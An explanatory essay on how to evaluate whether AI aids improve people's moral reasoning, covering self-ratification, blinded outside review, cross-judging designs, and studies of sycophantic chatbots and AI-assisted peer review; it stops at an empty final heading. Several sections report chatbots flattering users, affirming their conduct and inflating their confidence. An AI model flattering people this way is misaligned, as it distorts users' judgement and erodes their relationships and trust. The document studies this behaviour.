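# Independent reviewers as a check on AI-aided thinking when everyone uses the same AI

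## What self-ratification is and why outside reviewers are proposed

People use AI systems to think things through as well as to look things up. They ask a chatbot whether they treated a friend fairly, argue with it about euthanasia, or have it criticize a draft. The easiest way to find out whether this improves their thinking is to ask them. But months of using an AI can change a person's standards for good thinking, and the person will then answer using the new standards. When people approve of the change by those new standards, it is called self-ratification.

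In an imaginary trial, researchers recruit 400 volunteers and ask each to write down a view on assisted dying. Half of them, picked at random, then get an AI aid for three months, and the other half do without. At the end, everyone writes a reasoned position on assisted dying, which judges score from 0 to 10. Suppose 160 of the 200 aided volunteers (80%) prefer their later view to their original one.

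### Three explanations of the 80%

Perhaps the volunteers reason better because the aid showed them objections they had missed and they dropped some bad arguments. In that case, they are right to prefer their later view.

The aid may instead have persuaded them. It favored one side on assisted dying, they came to agree with it, and people naturally prefer their current view to one they have given up. On this account, their conclusion changed but their idea of a good argument did not.

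Alternatively, the volunteer's idea of a good argument may have changed too. In January she may have admired a text that took a side and argued from a case she knew, but by April she may admire one that lists considerations for each side and ends with a hedge. Suppose her January standards would give her first text a 7 and her later text a 5, while her April standards would reverse those scores. Only her April preference gets into the data, because the later text did not exist in January and nobody could have asked her to compare the two then.

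All three explanations predict high approval, so a high approval rate can't show which is right. In probability theory, the odds between two hypotheses after new evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If an 80% approval rate is about as probable among people who reason better as among people with new standards, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. More volunteers would not help, and a control group would help only a little. If 50% of the unaided volunteers also prefer their later view, the researchers can attribute the other 30 percentage points to the aid, but they still do not know how the aid produced them.

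The explanations can also be true together. Learning to reason includes learning to apply stricter standards to arguments, so a person who has really improved will often have changed standards too. A changed standard therefore doesn't prove that something went wrong, but it does mean that the person's approval is no longer an outside opinion on the change.

### Why researchers rely on later approval at all

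The volunteers' opinion of the result matters because moral and philosophical questions, unlike arithmetic problems, have no answer key. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog writes that the answers are "generally unverifiable". *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists several features that can make a problem hard to solve by calculation, and two of them fit the trial. The values at stake may not share a scale, as with relief from suffering and the protection of life. An outcome may also change the preferences of the person choosing, which is roughly what three months with a persuasive aid might do. Relying on the volunteers' approval is also attractive because researchers then need not decide for themselves who is right about assisted dying.

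Tasks with known answers make it possible to check whether a user's confidence is justified, and the results are mixed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot supplying examples. Among people using an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule. The chatbot kept producing examples that suited the user's current guess, and users became strongly committed to beliefs with little evidence behind them.

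*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more encouraging results. About 1,500 people each completed ten decision tasks from a set of 30, some after a conversation with a chatbot and some without one. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the standard chatbot made people more confident and reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Confidence also rose on tasks that depend on personal preferences. That increase may have been equally justified, but there is no error rate to check it against, and the same is true of the assisted dying trial.

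### The flattery experiments

The best-known experiments on people who approve of an aid that has swayed them concern sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them. In the main one, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone in their lives and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the study's 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards people rated how far they had been in the right, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair matters, and how good the AI's responses were.

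In two further experiments, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum whose readers judged the author to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either affirmed or criticised the author's conduct. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming reply compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of the response |
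|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Invented conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The people whose judgement had shifted in their own favour also thought better of the adviser. In the live chat, they trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They also noticed little of the flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a news report on the study, says participants called the flattering and the critical AI objective at the same rate. But in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased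 and disagreeing ones as highly biased.

The study had no neutral AI and no group without AI, so its figures give only the difference between the effects of a flattering AI and a critical one, not how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues also measured verdicts ("I was in the right") and not the standards behind them, so their result does not show that anyone's standards changed. It does show that high approval is compatible with the second explanation, persuasion, which is enough to rule out approval as proof of better reasoning.

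The closest evidence for a changed standard comes from a longer experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, a neutral or a challenging AI. The flattered group ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with them. In a separate study with 1,099 participants, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more, which is evidence against the explanation that flattery had simply turned people against those they were complaining about. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that effortless understanding from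 an AI raises the standard by which people judge human company. If they are right, this is the kind of change at issue, but the effect is small, and they inferred the higher standard from the ratings without measuring it directly.

More flattery does not always win more approval from users. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot told to be more flattering than usual, and people rated it slightly less useful than the standard one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model. The version told to put accuracy before agreement held on to more correct answers when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong one, with 81.9% of its final answers correct, against 59.6% for the unmodified model. In a separate test with 200 people discussing policy questions, that version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Making the model more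 flattering than its default did not raise approval. Because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, their results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. Users' approval of a chatbot seems loosely related to how well it serves their reasoning, and the relation can be positive or negative.

### When the aid alters the yardstick

The trouble with the 80% is an example of a more general problem. Evaluating something against a criterion is informative only if the thing being evaluated did not help produce the criterion. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, R. S. Kim calls the failure of this condition "post-deployment criterion endogeneity". "Endogenous" means that the criterion arises inside the process it is supposed to measure.

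Kim's main example is an AI system that infers from someone's language that the person is anxious. The inference then shapes the system's questions and advice, and some weeks later the person's description of how they feel matches the inference better than before. The better match doesn't show whether the system detected anxiety that was already there, made the person more anxious, or led them to describe an unchanged state in its vocabulary.

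The distortion can also make the system look worse than it is. Kim imagines a system that correctly predicts that a person will withdraw from other people and then helps to prevent it, which makes the prediction look wrong. Similarly, an aid that taught the volunteers to be harder on their own arguments might improve their reasoning but leave them liking their later view less. An approval rate of 50% could then accompany more improvement than a rate of 80%.

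Kim still counts the person's word as evidence, writing that "a changed person is causally situated evidence." The volunteers know things about their own reasoning that nobody else does. But anyone weighing their testimony has to take into account that the aid helped shape it, and someone else has to give a second opinion.

### Two ways to get a second opinion

One proposal is to bring in outside reviewers who took no part in producing the work. For example, a panel of ethicists could score all 400 positions on assisted dying without being told which came from the aided group (blinding). They would score the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog likewise says that philosophers who evaluate AI systems should grade competence rather than agreement. The aided group's positions should score higher than the unaided group's if the aid taught the volunteers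 to reason better, but not if it only persuaded them of a conclusion.

In the other proposal, cross-judging, the aided and unaided volunteers themselves score work from both groups. Suppose the aided judges score the aided positions 1.5 points higher on average. If the unaided judges do too, people can see what is good about those positions without having used the aid. If the unaided judges see no difference, only people who have used the aid prefer the aided positions, which suggests that using it changed their standards. Cross-judging therefore measures the interaction, which is the advantage aided judges see in aided work minus the advantage unaided judges see in it. The interaction is zero in the first case and 1.5 points in the second.

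Both checks assume that the judge's standards do not come from the aid. This has to hold for the ethicists in the first check and for the unaided volunteers in the second. Blinding cannot ensure it, because blinding only hides a fact about the essays from the judge. An ethicist who has spent two years discussing her own drafts with the same AI system may reward a careful hedge for the same reason the volunteer wrote one, without knowing who wrote the essay. Kim makes this point about medicine, where a clinician's later judgement is not an independent test of a system's classification if the clinician has already seen it.

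When the assumption fails, the judge's standards are contaminated. This means only that they causally depend on the aid: she would judge by different standards if she had never used it or met its output, directly or through other people. Her contaminated standards may be better than the ones she would otherwise have had. If two students of the same logic teacher both call an argument invalid, they are probably right, but the second student's agreement with the first is little evidence of whether the teacher is any good.

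Judges who have not already used AI are also getting harder to find. Conlon and Schwardmann note that by 2026 ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users. The 200 unaided volunteers went without the aid only for the three months of the trial, and many will have used a similar one the week before it began.

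## How to run a blinded outside review

Suppose the researchers recruit twelve ethicists to score the 400 positions on assisted dying. The researchers have to decide what the ethicists will see, what question they will answer, which cues to remove, how to order or pair the texts, and how many ethicists should read each one. Afterward, they also need to check whether the blinding worked. They should write all this down before anyone reads a text, because they may later be tempted to choose whichever question gives the answer they hoped for.

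### What judges see and what they answer

The ethicists need at least the final texts. They could also see each volunteer's January text, to look for improvement, but not the chat logs, which would reveal who had the aid. Extra material helps judges evaluate the work, but can also help them guess its source. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected undergraduate game theory problems from professors and from OpenAI's GPT-5, then asked 67 students who knew the subject to identify the source of each. Students who saw only the problems showed no sign of being able to tell, even when the researchers pooled their guesses. There was a faint sign of this ability among students who also saw worked solutions, even though the same AI had written all the solutions.

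You can ask reviewers for a preference, a score or marks against a rubric. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked professors which of two answers they would rather give a student, and allowed no ties. Asking for a preference suits a field without an agreed marking scheme, and ruling out ties yields some information even when the two answers are close. But the preferred answer may still be bad, so the professors could also flag any answer as harmful to learning.

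Scoring each text from 0 to 10 shows how good it is as well as which text is better, but two ethicists who think equally well of a text may give it different scores. A rubric makes judges more consistent and shows which features earned the marks, but whoever writes it decides in advance what counts as good reasoning.

If the texts are about assisted dying, the researchers could ask each ethicist to score the reasoning and to say separately whether they agree with the conclusion. If ethicists score texts they agree with two points higher, the conclusion may be affecting their scores. The researchers can then compare aided and unaided texts that reach the same conclusion.

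### Removing cues

Judges may recognise aided texts by their formatting, length or prose. The simplest remedy is to format every text the same way, delete any mention of the aid and set a word limit beforehand. Salinas and colleagues took roughly this approach, telling the AI systems to keep to the length of the professors' sample answers. They left in praise for the student's question because many professors had written such praise too.

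The prose may still reveal to reviewers who used an AI. When an AI writes the whole text, researchers can tell it to imitate the human author, but the volunteers in the assisted dying trial write their own texts.

A more drastic remedy is to have an AI rewrite everything. Golub and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reduce each problem, whether it came from the professors or GPT-5, to a terse summary and write a new problem from it. They could do this safely because a game theory problem has a solution, and they required the old solution to fit the new wording. An essay on assisted dying has no solution to check the rewrite against. If a volunteer writes that her father begged to die and she refuses to accept that he was confused, the AI might turn this into a sentence about weighing personal experience against concerns over mental capacity, which is a different and perhaps better argument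 than the one she made.

Rewriting also puts the AI's style into both sets of texts, so ethicists who have come to like AI prose no longer have that reason to favour the aided group. If the aided texts lead by 1.5 points before rewriting and 0.5 after, the lost point may have reflected only style, or the AI may have added to the unaided texts the careful reasoning that the other volunteers had learned from the aid. To investigate, the researchers can have one group of ethicists score the originals and another score the rewritten texts, and have a human editor check a sample for arguments the AI added or dropped.

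### Order, pairing and repeat scores

Each ethicist should receive equal numbers of AI-aided and unaided texts in random order. A harsh ethicist will then judge both kinds harshly, and fatigue will affect both equally.

If the ethicists compare pairs instead, the researchers should also randomise which text appears on the left. Comparing pairs avoids differences in how judges use a rating scale. The researchers can also match the pairs by conclusion, so that an ethicist who favours legalisation chooses between two texts that favour it, but matched pairs don't measure how the aid affected the conclusions. Pairs may also make AI prose easier to spot. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people identified AI texts more accurately when they saw them next to human ones. Some pairs should therefore contain two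 texts from the same group, so that a judge who identifies one text's group can't infer the other's.

More than one ethicist should read each text. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) used three raters for each piece of work. With three readers per text, 400 texts require 1,200 scores, or 100 from each of the twelve ethicists. If one ethicist's score is typically 2 points away from what a very large panel would give, the average of three is typically about 1.2 points away (2 divided by the square root of 3). Averaging does not reduce errors that the ethicists share, such as all twelve scoring hedged conclusions too highly.

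### Asking judges to guess

Once all the scores are in, each ethicist should guess which texts came from aided volunteers. Asking sooner would make them look for signs of AI while scoring. Researchers do not always explain how they kept judges blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, found that all 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding the assessors, but five gave no details of how they maintained it.

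Golub and colleagues provide a good model for this step. Each student classified 40 problems as AI or human, stated a level of confidence each time, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. On average they were right 50.9% of the time, no better than chance, and their most common mistake was to take an AI problem for a human one. The researchers then pooled all 2,680 guesses and compared the true labels with randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels fitted the guesses as well as the true ones only about 1.4% of the time, so the group had picked up a difference that no individual could reliably detect. A panel of ethicists could likewise respond to a difference that none of them can name.

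Detection rates in other studies vary with the readers and the texts. Golub and colleagues cite Fiedler and Döpke (2025), who found that experienced thesis supervisors identified AI passages with 57% accuracy, and Porter and Machery (2024), whose non-expert readers were 46.6% accurate on poems. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. People who got feedback after each pair became more accurate, so the researchers should withhold the correct answers until the review is over. Those without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, so an ethicist's confidence that she can tell is poor evidence that she can. In all these studies an AI wrote the AI texts outright, and the volunteers' own writing may be harder to classify.

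Reviewers can have a high rate of correct guesses even when the blinding worked. An ethicist who believes that AI helps people argue better may guess "aided" for the texts she scored highest. If the aid works, she will often be right without having recognised anyone's prose. The researchers should ask reviewers what each guess was based on, to separate guesses based on style ("it sounds like a chatbot") from those based on quality ("the argument was good").

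### What hiding the source removes

An outside reviewer wrote none of the 400 texts, so she has no conclusion of her own to defend, unlike the volunteers, who judged their own later views. Blinding also helps keep her attitude to AI from affecting her judgment. *Me vs. the machine?* found that people rated advice written by ChatGPT as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT than when they attributed it to another online worker. The effect is not always large. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people believed a nurse more than an AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more.

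In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried blinding on moral questions. They had GPT-4 answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in his style. The 187 judges included MBA students, members of the public and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Without knowing whether Appiah or GPT-4 had written the advice, they found both about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's when they had to choose.

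A second experiment, with 642 people, suggests how much the label mattered. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, reports that 72% of those who had seen no advice did not want it from an AI. Among people who read both answers, 53% preferred the human one when they knew the source and 46% when they did not. Hiding the source lowered the preference for the human answer by seven points, and reading the advice seems to have changed preferences more. Appiah attributed the result to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average". If so, blind judges may have preferred advice that matched what they already thought, and blinding does not prevent that.

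### How much blinding changes results in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of blinding most directly in clinical trials. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and another from the unblinded ones. The odds ratio is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group.

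The unblinded odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Where blinded assessors found a ratio of 0.80, for example, unblinded assessors would on average find about 0.51, which makes the treatment look much better. Judges can agree most of the time and still give a misleading result. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and in the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

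The larger MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), had a different result. It compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses, which covered 1,153 trials in total. In the 397 trials where observers judged subjective outcomes, the unblinded odds ratios were on average 1.01 times the blinded ones (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). The study also found no evidence that blinding patients or healthcare providers changed the estimated treatment effects on average.

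Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessments of largely the same patients, whereas Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which may differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions might use blinding less often and find smaller benefits, which could hide exaggeration by unblinded assessors. The measured gap would also narrow if blinded assessors in some trials discovered the treatment partway through. But few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be untypical. A later synthesis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concludes from comparisons within trials that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. From comparisons between trials, it concludes only that they may. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where it is feasible.

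The comparison within trials seems the better guide for the assisted dying study, and the researchers can repeat it with little extra work. They can tell a few additional ethicists which participants had the aid, then compare these ethicists' scores with the blinded scores for the same texts.

### The standard stays in place

Blinding does not change what a judge considers good work. Asirvatham and colleagues gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to recommend how a university could get its alumni to notice and use its merchandise shop. Depending on their class, students received access to ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Twenty master's students, whom the researchers had trained to use a marketing rubric, scored the recommendations from 1 to 5.

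Access to ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 with neither ChatGPT nor training in causal reasoning. About half of the gain remained after the researchers allowed for the number of ideas, coherence and other features of the text. The training led students to explain why their proposals would work and when they would fail, and made their ideas more varied, but did not raise their scores. The raters gave higher scores to solutions with more ideas and marked down unusual ones.

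ChatGPT also brought students' solutions closer to the recommendations of three experts, which the researchers had collected in interviews so that the experts would not use AI. The high scores were therefore not just a quirk of the raters. But a rubric that rewarded unusual solutions might have favoured the students with the causal training, and hiding who had used ChatGPT would not have changed what the rubric rewarded.

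### The law professors' verdict

Salinas and colleagues ran something close to the planned review, with experts judging questions that often have no single right answer. They invited all 60 professors who had taught contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16 took part. The professors submitted questions that first-year students might ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40, ranging from case summaries to policy questions. Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, aiming to spend no more than three minutes on each and to do no research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, the latter with access to the casebook, also answered the questions.

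In August 2025 the professors made 2,918 blinded comparisons, never judging their own answers. Some compared the two AI systems with each other. In the rest, the professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, with similar results for every type of question. Each of the 16 professors preferred the AI's answer in at least 56% of cases. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. They tended to prefer longer answers, but length and other measurable features of style did not explain all of the AI's advantage. The result applies to answers that professors wrote in a hurry, and they might have written better ones with more time and access to sources.

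Salinas and colleagues then asked whether the professors were applying a common standard or just shared a preference for AI answers. They measured how often two professors made the same choice between the same two answers, and compared this with the lowest agreement possible given the AI's win rate. That minimum is |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of votes for the AI, so a win rate of 75% gives a minimum of 50%. Actual agreement averaged between about 65% and 77%, depending on the type of question. They interpreted the agreement above the minimum as a sign of a shared professional standard.

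That reading relies on too low a baseline for chance agreement. If two professors choose independently and each picks the AI's answer 75% of the time, they will both pick it in 56.25% of cases and both reject it in 6.25%. They will therefore agree 62.5% of the time, even if all they share is a preference for AI answers. Agreement is far above this only on the policy questions, where it is 77%.

Another problem is that Salinas and colleagues calculate the floor separately for each pair of answers, using only the votes on that pair. If four professors split two against two, the floor is zero, but two of the six pairings of professors agree, so agreement is 33%. If they split three to one, the floor and the agreement are both 50%, and if all four vote the same way, both are 100%. Agreement therefore never falls below the floor, and exceeds it only when each answer gets at least two votes.

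Another of their analyses is better evidence of a shared standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's when the other judges had also favoured the colleague's. A general liking for AI could not produce this pattern.

The professors and the AI systems could share a standard for more than one reason. The professors may have acquired it in law school and years of teaching, and the AI systems may have learned it from legal writing. Fifteen of the 16 professors had tenure, for a median of 16 years, so they must have formed much of their idea of a good answer before chatbots existed. Alternatively, by 2025 the professors could have read many chatbot answers, generated by themselves or their students, and begun to expect a good answer to look like one. Their agreement would then partly reflect the AI's influence on them, which is called shared contamination.

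The AI may have learned the profession's standard, or the professors may have moved towards the AI's. In either case, blinded experts would agree with one another and prefer the AI. Both explanations also fit the finding that Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, acting as a judge, matched the majority of professors about as often as the professor closest to the majority did.

Knowing how much the professors used AI themselves would help to separate the two. In the supplement, Salinas and colleagues compare the 16 participants with the 44 other professors by gender, law school ranking, tenure and years since tenure, but they do not record AI use. They also do not report asking the professors to guess which answers came from an AI. If the heaviest users had shown the strongest preference for AI answers, exposure would look more likely, although people who already like such answers may also use AI more.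 With 16 judges, the researchers could have detected only a strong relationship. Still, a question about AI use takes a minute to answer, and the twelve ethicists should answer it before they see the first text.

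## How aided and unaided groups can judge each other's work

Asking only twelve ethicists about their AI use could reveal only a strong link between exposure and scores. Cross-judging builds the comparison into the trial by using the 400 volunteers as judges. Because the trial assigned the aid at random, 200 of them have had it for three months and 200 otherwise similar people have not.

### The design

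Aided and unaided judges each score both aided and unaided texts, which gives four averages in a two-by-two table. Suppose every volunteer scores ten texts, five from each group and never their own. That makes 4,000 scores, or ten per text, and the researchers can arrange for five of each text's scores to come from aided judges and five from unaided ones. Both groups of judges then score the same texts, so neither gets a better batch. Within these limits, the researchers assign texts at random. Like the ethicists, the volunteers should not be told the source of each text, and they should also guess it at the end.

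The aided volunteers should score without the AI. If they could paste in a text and copy the AI's answer, the researchers would be measuring the AI's preferences instead of how three months of using it had affected the volunteers' own. The unaided volunteers should also not use the AI until they have finished scoring.

If the aid pushed its users towards legalisation, aided judges will agree with aided texts more often and may score them higher for that reason alone. This would look like a change in the judges' standards even though only their conclusions had changed. The researchers can check for this by comparing texts that reach the same conclusion, as they did with the ethicists.

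### A model of the scores

A simple model shows what the four averages can reveal:

score = quality + g × s + noise

Here s is how far a text shows features the AI favours, such as a list of considerations on each side and a hedge at the end, and g is the extra credit a judge gives for each unit of s because of her exposure. If g is negative, her exposure leads her to mark those features down. Noise covers everything else that moves a score, and it roughly averages out over many scores.

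For any group of judges, the average aided text scores its quality plus g times its s, and so does the average unaided text. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain those judges see:

gain seen = true gain + g × (difference in s)

Each group of judges sees the same true gain, plus its own g times the difference in s. Subtracting the unaided judges' gain from the aided judges' gain removes the true gain and leaves the interaction:

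interaction = (g of aided judges − g of unaided judges) × (difference in s)

Suppose aided texts are truly 0.2 points better and have an s of 1, while unaided texts have an s of 0. Aided judges have a g of 1.0 and unaided judges a g of 0. If the average unaided text deserves a 5, the scores are:

| | Unaided texts | Aided texts | Gain seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Aided judges | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

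The interaction is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the aid had truly improved the texts by 3 points or made them 3 points worse, so the interaction alone can't show whether the aid helped. The unaided judges' figure equals the true gain only if their own g is 0, which is doubtful if they have used similar AI systems. The interaction also can't show which group is right, because aided judges may have learned to notice a merit that the others miss.

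If aided judges are a point harsher on everything, both of their averages fall by a point and they still see a gain of 1.2, so differences in severity cancel out. Differences in what individual judges reward do not cancel, and they can be large. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. In their simplest model, severity explained 26% of the variation in ratings and differences between papers explained 18%. When they let each expert give different weight to features such as novelty or usefulness for teaching, these personal weights explained 49.5% of the variation, severity explained 11.5%, and papers and journals combined explained 7%. The 49.5% may be too high, because the experts chose the feature labels themselves and most papers had only one rating. Still,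 g will probably vary a good deal among the aided judges, so the researchers need many judges to estimate its average.

The model also combines many features into a single s. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, started from a similar formula, in which a reader's score for a story is a sum of its features, with weights specific to that reader. They measured 17 features, including sentence length and shifts in emotion. A method that allowed features to combine in more complicated ways predicted readers' preferences better than the weighted sum. An aided judge might likewise reward a hedge after a balanced discussion but dislike the same hedge if the discussion was one-sided.

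Researchers can test the idea behind s by having assistants count hedges and opposing considerations in all 400 texts, then checking whether aided judges also give extra credit to unaided texts that contain them. If they do, the aided judges are probably responding to those features and not to some other trace of the aid.

### Reading the results

The gains below are invented, and each has more than one possible explanation.

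| Gain aided judges see | Gain unaided judges see | Interaction | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | The texts improved by standards both groups hold |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Most of the gain is visible only to people who used the aid |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | The aid made the texts better by one standard and worse by another |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | Using the aid made judges less impressed by what it produces |
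| 0 | 0 | 0 | The aid did little that either group rewards |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | The texts got worse by standards both groups hold |

The interaction can be zero even if the judges' standards have changed. For example, the volunteers may have come to admire balanced, hedged essays without learning to write them. Aided and unaided texts would then have the same s, so the interaction would be zero however large the aided judges' g was.

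A negative interaction could arise because people who use a chatbot every day get tired of its habits, or learn to recognise them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people label 300 articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one. Aided judges might therefore recognise aided work more often than unaided judges, despite the blinding, and mark down work they suspect was aided, although such work should be harder to spot when volunteers wrote the text themselves. Comparing the two groups' guesses about which work was aided would show whether this happened. The aid may also have made its users stricter, so that they notice when an essay lists considerations without weighing them.

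Differences in how the two groups use the scale can also produce an interaction. If unaided judges put nearly everything between 5 and 7 while aided judges range from 2 to 9, the same difference in quality will look larger in the aided judges' scores. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the statistics, describes an interaction as removable if converting the scores to another scale eliminates it. Opposite verdicts are not removable, because stretching or squeezing the scale can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. The researchers should therefore compare how widely the two groups spread their scores, and repeat the analysis using each judge's ranking of her ten texts.

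They also need more data to estimate an interaction than the average gain. With equal numbers of scores in the four cells, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average gain, as the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. If the interaction is also half as large as the average gain, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many scores. Its likely size depends on the pattern, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* bases its sample-size advice on this. Opposite verdicts produce a large interaction, while gains of 1.2 and 0.9 produce one of only 0.3.

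If noise typically moves a score by 2 points and g typically differs from its group's average by 1 point, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.16 with 400 judges scoring ten texts each. The trial would almost certainly detect an interaction of 1.0 but would miss one of 0.3 about half the time. Having each judge read 20 texts would reduce the standard error to about 0.13, and doubling the number of judges instead would reduce it to about 0.11.

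### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

In the largest study of this kind of interaction, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, where reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text an AI had written, and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. Their AI-assisted reviewers had used AI to write the review, whereas the aided volunteers would judge without AI.

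Their main results come from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, which publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

| | Other papers | AI-assisted papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviews | 5.12 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| AI-assisted reviews | 5.37 | 4.78 | −0.59 |

Reviewers with and without AI both rated AI-assisted papers lower than other papers, but those with AI marked them down by about 0.38 points less. Adjusting for subject area hardly changed this difference (0.376, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53). It looked as if reviewers who used AI went easier on authors who used AI.

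Those averages compare different papers, so Sharma and colleagues also examined the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. AI-assisted reviews rated AI-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than other reviews of the same papers did. For the remaining papers, the gap was 0.244 points. The difference between the two gaps, called the interaction, was 0.096 points, with a p-value of 0.058, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

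They then sorted the papers into four quality bands. They measured quality by one randomly chosen human review of each paper, which they left out of the comparison. No band showed a significant difference, with estimates ranging from −0.09 to 0.37, but the top band contained only 29 AI-assisted papers, so real favouritism could have gone undetected there. A separate analysis found a significant interaction among papers of middling quality, but it again compared different papers.

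Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favouritism to weak papers combined with lenient reviews. AI-assisted reviews gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than other reviews did, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, and gave good papers about the same. AI-assisted papers were also more likely to be weak. Suppose lenient reviewers add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to the rest. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and other papers gain 0.2. This produces an interaction of 0.2 points, even though every reviewer treats papers of the same quality alike.

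This mechanism seems to account for only part of the 0.38. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers in the four bands were in the weakest one, compared with 28% of the others. Extra leniency of 0.45 points for papers in that band, and none for the rest, would therefore produce an interaction of about 0.11. This is close to what remained when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, but far below the raw 0.38. Much of the rest may have come from which papers got which reviews. If the AI-assisted papers that drew AI-assisted reviews were better than those that did not, the raw averages would suggest favouritism, and comparing reviews of the same paper would remove that effect.

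Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7, so its scores barely differed between AI-assisted papers and others. Human reviewers rated the AI-assisted papers lower. On the ICLR 2025 papers, this produced an interaction of 0.625 points between the type of reviewer and AI assistance. The interaction disappeared among accepted papers, which included few weak papers for GPT-4o to overrate.

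### Why chance should assign both works and judges

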